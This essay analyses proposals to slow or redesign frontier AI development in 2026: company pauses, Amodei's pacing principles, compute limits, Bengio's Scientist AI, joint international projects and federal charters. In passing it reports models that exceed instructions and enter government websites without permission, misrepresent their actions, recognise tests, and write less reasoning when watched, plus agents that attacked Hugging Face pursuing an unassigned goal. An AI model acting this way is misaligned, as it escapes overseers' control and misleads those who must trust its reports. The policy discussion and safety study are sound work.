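Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sought a more limited restriction. He sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed young people, for example by offering guidance on self-harm. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November.

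This order would be easier to defend than a freeze, since OpenAI could keep working under independent oversight. But it fits Florida's original complaint poorly. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the obvious remedy is to change how it treats teenagers, and an overseer of all new models would spend most of their time on other things. Florida would have a better argument for general oversight if it relied on the July attack.

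Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms to users. They want penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so the order might amount to a ban even though the condition sounds moderate.

After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A judge may see less need to order a company to stop something it has already stopped. But courts are usually wary of dismissing a case for that reason, because a company that pauses voluntarily can start again once the case is over.

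## The slowdowns at AI companies in 2026

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. It goes further than audits, which let companies develop AI as fast as they like, but not as far as the halts that Sanders, Casar and the four nonprofits wanted. If pacing would reduce the danger enough, a halt fails even the forecast version of the insufficiency test. In 2026 most calls for pacing came from inside AI companies, two of which slowed parts of their own work.

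### The staff letter and OpenAI's two pauses

In late July, employees of every leading American AI company published an open letter, which more than 1,300 people signed, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow down automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

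Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress. They found good evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They therefore proposed conditional pacing, in which the government would decide in advance which automated research is too risky. If companies crossed that line, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

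OpenAI's first pause came in August. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported on August 19 that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of security risks in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and that OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

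Astra recognized about half of the tests as tests, so its good behavior in them proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it in early September anyway. The pause gave people time to find a problem, but nobody had to solve it before the release.

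The second pause came in late September and was to last until OpenAI had more safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without permission. Days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model misrepresented its actions more often than earlier ones and used outside tools without asking the user.

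This was close to the conditional pause that people debated in 2023, except that OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether the company had met it. By late November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, but he had become more cautious for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

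He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
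3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

Other executives quickly agreed in general terms. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model protects people from criminals who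 would misuse it but does little about the danger Amodei described, since the Hugging Face attack started inside a company.

President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, did not accept the call either, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses two objections from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, that product liability might be enough and that an eighteen-month pause would delay cures for cancer. The first is Dickinson's view that ordinary law can deal with harm after it happens, which is weak when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. The second is a fair objection to an eighteen-month pause, but the loss would be smaller under pacing because medical research would still benefit from better models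 in the meantime.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This charge has some basis. Amodei wants to keep American limits on chip exports, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China would be cooperating on a slowdown with a country that was also trying to keep it behind.

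### The second essay

By November 30, when Amodei published the second part, Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Amodei now proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI gives a full account of them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
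- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- The government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

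The first three are lesser reforms, although the second goes further than Amodei did in June, when he wanted the government to have the power only to block releases. The last two directly limit the speed of development. The waiting period is meant to prevent extreme recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. He also thinks no company should attempt it.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research for 14 days. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent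 commitments.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic used the postponement to move dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring, with well over 100 more to follow, and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued meanwhile.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators would be a more dependable check, because they could compare the company's plans from before the announcement with how it used its chips afterward.

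### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of the technology's benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a long halt by America alone, but much weaker against a short one. The AI Futures Project's August proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, put the American lead at four to eight months. The project, a group of forecasters who worry about AI takeover, thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap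 would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones.

Amodei accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own. But if the lead is worth about a year, it allows only the lower end of the year or two he hoped to gain. Anything more depends on an agreement with China, which he expects to be the hardest step. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If every increase in the lead makes people want a larger one, America may never feel safe enough to slow down.

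Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely matters most, because he says he would change his mind if he lost it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would persuade him that he was wrong. His condition for changing his mind would be much more useful if he named some test results or incidents that would lead Anthropic to stop.

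The AI Futures Project would reverse the order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing research on AI capabilities as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the project's Plan A. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei and Lifland agree about most of the dangers, so they disagree about a halt largely because they disagree about how long alignment research will take.

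### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of AI progress, which it uses to compare policies. It runs the model with and without a policy and measures how much later AI reaches two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays:

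| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

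These are medians of wide distributions, and some of the assumptions are generous. The estimate for the legal wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The forecasters' median dates for when AI will automate all software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. They can still estimate the effect of a delay better than the dates, because an error in the starting date partly cancels out when they compare two runs of the same forecasting model.

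Postponing a large pretraining run by six weeks achieves so little because pretraining is only one part of the work. In the meantime, researchers can test new methods at a smaller scale, refine existing models and use those models to write code, and the later run benefits from what they learn. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty against superintelligence, estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 12% less compute for the same result. A run that would have taken 100 days then takes 88, so the company recovers 12 of the 42 lost days from better methods alone. The other 30 days delay one model, but research can continue with the previous one, which is nearly as good.

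A waiting period does more because it slows the research itself. Researchers must use an older model than they otherwise would, and this happens again with every new model. The effect grows as AI does more of the research, which is probably why the waiting period delays the second milestone more than the first. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have little reason to oppose the waiting period, since on their view it would slow companies down very little.

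Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different delays. A product released six weeks late can lose customers to a rival, while the research behind it is delayed by only days. The safety case for pacing depends on the delay to research. Lifland estimates that even the legal wait would gain two to five months of the year or two that Amodei wanted. To gain the rest, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the fifth principle would have to provide most of the remaining delay. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months.

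### Capability thresholds or limits on compute

Amodei would enforce that fifth principle by barring a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds until its safeguards had improved to match. AI Futures Project would instead limit how much compute companies use for AI research. Under one version, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which it would publish. The remaining 5% could go toward making models more capable.

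Thresholds are better targeted than a fixed limit on compute because they slow a company down only when its models are dangerous. They also reward the company for choosing a safer design or spending more on monitoring. A fixed limit slows harmless research as well, and it gains most of its time early on, when models are relatively weak and extra time is less valuable than it would be later.

Someone has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies would press the assessors for favorable answers, and a hostile government could use the same judgments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute applies equally to everyone, and auditors can check it by looking at what the chips are doing. Companies would still look for ways around it, for example by having a customer generate training data and send it back.

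In August, the AI Futures Project thought a well-run system of risk limits would be the best regime, though it would take longer to prepare. By December, the project's emphasis had changed, and Lifland was arguing that such a system was the wrong way to pace development for now because the science of risk assessment is too immature. The experience with Astra supports him. If a model recognizes half of its tests, an assessor can't be confident that it has stayed below a threshold for dangerous behavior.

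OpenAI suggested a simpler measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on November 22 that companies agree not to pass common limits until they can monitor their models better. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on November 30, but did not say who would check the numbers or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Perplexity is harder to argue about than a general judgment of risk. However, Pachocki acknowledged that it is difficult to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar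 la IA a las personas*.

Waiting periods and limits on compute look like the better choice for the next year or two, because inspectors could start enforcing them before anyone has reliable tests. Thresholds could replace them later. The government would need embedded evaluators under either system, since both depend on knowing what companies do internally.

### Whether pacing serves incumbents

Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to slow the race while they were ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to police itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He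 argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut everyone else out, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials in charge. Others suspected that executives wanted an excuse to spend less on data centers, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*.

The proposals don't fit the charge very well. A speed limit would hold back the leader most, because its rivals could keep working until they reached the same limit. Small companies would be exempt. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. An incumbent looking for protection would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that obey it from lawsuits.

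Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that surfaced in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that the company's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, despite what its chief executive wrote. Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November, but until it supports a bill with the essay's terms, the draft is stronger evidence of what it wants than the essay.

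Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price can't show why people bought, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to harm the company much.

A rule can help incumbents even if its supporters are sincere, so its design matters more than their motives. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should avoid disadvantaging cautious companies or concentrating power in a few companies. A limit on each company's research compute meets that standard fairly well, and better than a license that depends on an official's opinion of the applicant.

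### What voluntary slowing has shown

AI companies showed some real restraint in 2026. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and it gave up a model it had planned to sell. That is more restraint than the companies' weakened promises to pause had suggested. Altman also adopted the idea of embedded evaluators soon after Amodei proposed it, and the White House accord later recommended something similar. Amodei hoped for this kind of imitation when he founded Anthropic, and calls it a "race to the top".

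But companies copied the easier step much more readily than the harder one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was holding back its own new models. OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Anthropic's 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Homeland Security News Wire compares the situation to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

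This is good evidence that voluntary pacing is not enough, as Amodei himself says, but not evidence against binding pacing, which no government has tried. Under the strict version of the insufficiency test, the next step is therefore a law with waiting periods or limits on compute. Under the forecast version, supporters of a halt have a reasonable case against a legal wait of 60 to 90 days by itself, since it would probably gain only a few months. Their case is weaker against a much longer wait combined with a strict limit on compute, which would come close to a halt while letting some research continue.

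Congress may not pass such a law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes pacing, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects that supporters could win over that many only by weakening the rules, unless the public becomes more worried.

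## Proposals to redesign how AI is built

A redesign would change the kind of AI being built or the kind of organization that builds it, whereas pacing would have the same companies build the same kind of AI more slowly. The philosopher Karl Popper worried about redesigns of whole societies. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he distinguished two approaches to reform, piecemeal and utopian social engineering.

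A piecemeal engineer picks a specific evil, such as unemployment, changes an institution to reduce it, compares the result with the forecast and corrects the mistakes. A utopian engineer starts with a plan for the whole of society and changes many institutions at once to fit it. Popper's main objection to the utopian approach was that people can't learn from it. Every reform has unintended effects, and if conditions get worse after a government changes one thing, people can usually trace the cause, but no one can tell which change went wrong if it changed everything at once.

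Popper was not a conservative. He had been a socialist in his youth, and he still wanted the state to protect the poor from the economically powerful. He favored small steps as a reliable way to improve society, whereas Burke also wanted to preserve what already existed. Popper allowed for large reforms too, writing in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the two kinds of engineer differ less in the scale of their changes than in their caution and readiness for surprises.

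A standard objection is that people can't improve some systems part by part. In 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, because switching cars first and trucks a month later would have caused fatal crashes. Mökander (2021) argues more generally in *On the Limits of Design* that the parts of a complex problem interact, so solving each one separately may not solve the whole. Competition between AI companies may be such a problem, since a company that is alone in adopting a safer but slower design can lose to the rest. Popper could reply that Sweden changed one rule, after years of preparation, and could count the accidents afterward.

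It therefore matters whether people can try a redesign of AI on a small scale alongside the present system, whether it requires halting development first, and whether they can undo it.

### A different kind of system

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the 2023 pause letter, thinks recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face stem from how companies train AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes two causes. Models first learn to imitate the writing of people, who had goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, adjusting the model through trial and error so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The resulting model acts as if it were pursuing whatever earned rewards, and staying in operation or gaining more control helps with almost any goal. Bengio expects the misbehavior to get worse as models improve, unless developers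 change the training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its intended uses were scientific research, checking what AI agents propose to do, and eventually building more capable AI safely. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its pursuit of goals and the actions open to it. LawZero plans to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

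Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in detail:

1. Software rewrites most of the training text as records of who said what. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes the statement that its author wrote this. Only things like proofs, program outputs and direct measurements count as facts.
2. Developers train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. To explain why somebody made a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. People can then ask it about the world, and not just about what a person would say.
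3. Developers judge the predictor only by how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. They never reward it for what happens after it answers, so manipulating people would gain it nothing in training.
4. Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the predictor how likely that answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the added risk is above a chosen limit.

Bengio compares the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will react to it foolishly.

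As part of their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group the predictors that training might produce by how well they fit the data. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, the chance is at most C × R. To take invented figures, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

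The values of C and R are unknown. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause the disasters they have in mind only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordinated underestimation. Both expectations are plausible but would have to be tested on real models. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions written to trick the predictor, or agents that developers build on top of it.

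Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not settled what its final product would be. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. At the end of 2026, Scientist AI has a detailed theory and substantial funding but no product to compare with a frontier model.

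Customers, however, want agents that book flights and write software, which a system that only estimates probabilities can't do. Bengio accepted this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. He said that in the short term, companies could add the predictor to their existing agents as a guardrail that blocks actions it rates as too dangerous. Later, LawZero would build its own agent by repeatedly using the predictor to estimate which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm.

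The second answer may be right, but it concerns the kind of system that the published proof leaves out. The guardrail has a different weakness, which is that a clever agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Bengio wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can also block actions when the estimate is low. This should help, but the proof doesn't cover trick questions, and an untrusted agent is likely to produce them.

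Some critics also expect Scientist AI to be less capable than its rivals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't act will struggle to learn what causes what, because correlations in old data often fit several explanations. It also warns that even a harmless question about curing cancer could produce a plan that includes building an agent. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from records of what other people and systems did, and can work out which new experiment would be most informative. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than present models because it has to reason in explicit steps. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it worked better, but Bengio thinks they are too busy competing to try it.

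Experiments can settle much of this at modest cost. LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than ten billion adjustable numbers, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain larger existing models with the new method, which is cheaper than training from scratch but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio says the benchmark scores of most open models drop after almost any further training, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to the tests, so a drop won't necessarily mean the new method makes models less capable. Success in small models also may not carry over to frontier models, which would cost billions to train from scratch.

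Still, Scientist AI does well by Popper's standard. Researchers can try it beside the present system without halting development, and a company can remove the guardrail if it works badly. LawZero's release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), goes too far in claiming "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because customers want more from AI than accurate predictions. But companies can find out how large the trade-off is before they commit.

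However, a guardrail leaves the present developers and methods in place, so it is a less radical reform by itself. The redesign would be to replace agents trained by reinforcement learning with Scientist AI. A company that is winning with such agents has little reason to switch, so governments might have to require it. Bengio can build Scientist AI without a halt, but a halt would make it less likely that others build something dangerous first. He wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

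### A different builder

People who want governments to build advanced AI together often cite CERN as a model. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954 to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Proposals for joint AI development are usually more restrictive than CERN, which never stopped anyone else from building a particle accelerator and competed with American laboratories for decades. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure facility with the exclusive right to train models above a compute threshold. A global moratorium would prohibit everyone else from training such models, and member states would monitor chips to enforce it.

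A government might get a similar result without an explicit ban. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act lets an American president control the distribution of essential supplies. A president could perhaps use it to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this is likely, and Congress or the courts might object.

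A single builder would have nobody to race, so it could take more time over safety, and governments could help protect its models from theft. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organization Forethought, compares a joint project by a limited group of countries to regulated private companies and to a project led by the United Nations. The joint project would be easier to set up than a UN project and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. Forethought tentatively favors the joint project but worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions.

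Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests a better precedent than CERN. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organization that owned a global system of communications satellites. Like AI, satellites were valuable both commercially and strategically, and Forethought argues that the United States and its allies gained more from working together than America would have alone. But voting power depended on investment, so the United States began with a majority. The Soviet Union stayed out and later helped found a rival, Intersputnik. This did little harm, but a rival AI project would bring back the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

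Concentrated power is the other main danger. Bengio would start with a coalition of democracies, perhaps ten governments, under a treaty that stops any one of them from taking control. The coalition would later open to the rest of the world. Wiblin objected that the members' leaders could act together against outsiders, or even against their own citizens. Bengio answered that the treaty must clearly commit members to the public good. That commitment is weak protection if the members control the most powerful technology in the world and no outsider can enforce it.

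The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modeled the effects of pacing, makes a different proposal in *AI 2040*, a long scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July. Under its recommendation, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, the two countries first agree to pause capabilities research temporarily. Rodriguez and Cox write that roughly ten years of slower and more transparent development follow, partly to avoid concentrating power in a few hands. The planners prefer this to a permanent pause, which they expect to collapse within years or decades, and they think secret projects become a greater danger the longer such a pause lasts.

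An agreement between nations called the Consortium would govern development. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each side could destroy the other's most valuable AI investments if it thought they were unsafe, but the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. One argument for the Consortium is that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single global dictator. This is true but sets a low standard. Responding to this argument, a commenter on the critique doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would not accept being outvoted.

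*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a problem that is probably harder. Inspectors can discover that a country has broken the agreement, but inspection doesn't give the country a reason to keep to it when its leaders change or it pulls ahead. This matters more for Plan A than for a short pause because Plan A's agreement has to last through several American elections.

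Governments could try parts of these proposals on a small scale by opening a joint safety laboratory, practicing inspections of each other's data centers or sharing a register of chips. Canada and Germany are already funding a modest joint project at LawZero, which didn't require anyone to stop work. But a joint laboratory that left everyone else free to continue would be one more competitor. The main benefit, an end to the race, appears only when the others stop, so a pilot can't show whether the full project would work. Sweden couldn't test its switch to driving on the right with a pilot either, but it could look at countries that already drove on that side.

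The single project also needs a moratorium, and Plan A begins with a pause, so their supporters have to justify both a halt and a new institution. If the institution turned out badly, it would be hard to undo, because a single project would hold the chips, the staff and the best models, and its leaders would have the motive and the means to resist breaking it up. With no other builder to compare it with, people would also struggle to tell whether an accident came from the project's design or would have happened anyway. Burke's warning about a National Assembly that gathered all power to itself applies fairly directly.

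Plan A is better on this point because the pause is temporary and each country can monitor the other. But if the Consortium collapsed after several years, the race would resume, perhaps between more hostile rivals. The planners themselves raise this objection to a permanent pause.

### A different legal form

American companies normally form under state law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would also ban superintelligence, frontier AI companies would hold federal charters that the government could revoke. Sanders and Casar call revocation the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also create a department to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their existence. Its staff would therefore need access to training runs and internal tests, much as federal examiners have access to all the affairs of a national bank.

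The effect of a charter depends on its conditions. If it only requires companies to report incidents, it is a lesser reform. It becomes a redesign if it changes the company's purpose, for example by giving directors a legal duty to put public safety ahead of shareholders' returns, or by giving the public seats on the board. Full access for regulators would be valuable under either kind of charter, because the July attack began in a test that no outsider could see.

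Congress could probably introduce AI charters without halting development. When it created national bank charters in 1863, state-chartered banks stayed open. Two years later it taxed state banks' notes, which pushed many of those banks to convert to national charters. American banks can still choose between a state and a federal charter. Congress could first offer AI charters to developers who volunteer, reward them with government contracts, and make charters compulsory once regulators had learned which conditions work. The case for charters therefore doesn't depend on the pause in the bill.

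Congress could also repeal a charter law or amend its conditions, but revoking an individual charter is much harder to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after its 2002 conviction in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Revoking an AI company's charter would also disrupt the people and businesses that rely on its models, so officials would probably hesitate even when they had good reason to act. They would need lesser penalties, such as suspending a single project, and a court that could review a revocation before it took effect.

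### Gradual change in a fast-moving industry

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for caution about large designs. Mökander applies Hayek's distinction between *cosmos*, an unplanned order that grows out of many people's actions, such as a language, and *taxis*, an order that somebody makes for a purpose, such as an army. Planners struggle to redesign a cosmos because the knowledge that keeps it working is scattered among its members, and because a small change can have large and unexpected effects. Mökander therefore recommends that policymakers introduce a design in stages, watch how people and institutions respond, and adapt it. He also wants them to consider the system as a whole, including how its parts interact.

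Frontier AI mixes Hayek's two kinds of order. A company's training program is a taxis, an order that a few managers planned and could plan differently. The customers, suppliers and researchers around the companies form something much closer to a cosmos, an order that nobody planned. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against a single world project, whose leaders would have to decide what AI everybody needs, than against a new training method or a charter. It is also a poor defense of leaving the industry alone, because competition is good at discovering what customers will pay for, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not party to the sale.

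Gradual implementation works only if the results arrive before the system has changed too much for them to be useful. Suppose LawZero demonstrates its guardrail in 2027, companies spend a year testing it, and training and assessing a full-scale Scientist AI then takes two years. The results would arrive in about 2030, when superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario if governments do nothing. These dates are guesses, but they show how a sensible series of pilots could finish too late.

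Building the larger designs quickly wouldn't make them safer, though. Governments would need years to negotiate a joint project, and if they rushed it, they would have less time to find its faults. It makes more sense to start several pilots at once, including rivals to Scientist AI, and to slow frontier development while they run. Waiting periods or limits on research compute could slow it without stopping the industry. If those proved too weak, a gradualist could support a temporary halt for the same reason biologists supported one in 1974, to give people time to find out which precautions work. Supporters of the halt would have to say in advance which results they were waiting for and what would happen if the pilots failed.

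## Where the comparison with conservative theory holds and where it breaks down

O'Hara put the burden of proof on the innovator, and Burke and Oakeshott took a similar position. People can't apply this rule to frontier AI until they agree on who the innovator is. A government that shuts down part of a large industry is doing something new, and so is a company that tries to build a machine more capable than any person.

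### Who the innovator is

In 2026 the magazine Compact published an essay that presents the AI companies as the innovators. Its author defines conservatism as preferring the devil you know, and argues that no conservative can approve of a society leaping in the dark. On this view AI is the ultimate unknown devil, yet the politician asking for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence is Bernie Sanders, America's best-known socialist. The author sees a precedent in the Sanders of a decade ago, who was tolerant of gun ownership and skeptical of mass immigration, like an older left that wanted to protect working people's way of life as well as raise their pay.

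President Trump called AI risk a hoax pushed by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" (Nicastro, 2026), which casts the people warning about AI, rather than those building it, as the radicals. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro's article in *The American Conservative*, argues that conservatives should be wary of swift and radical change wherever it comes from.

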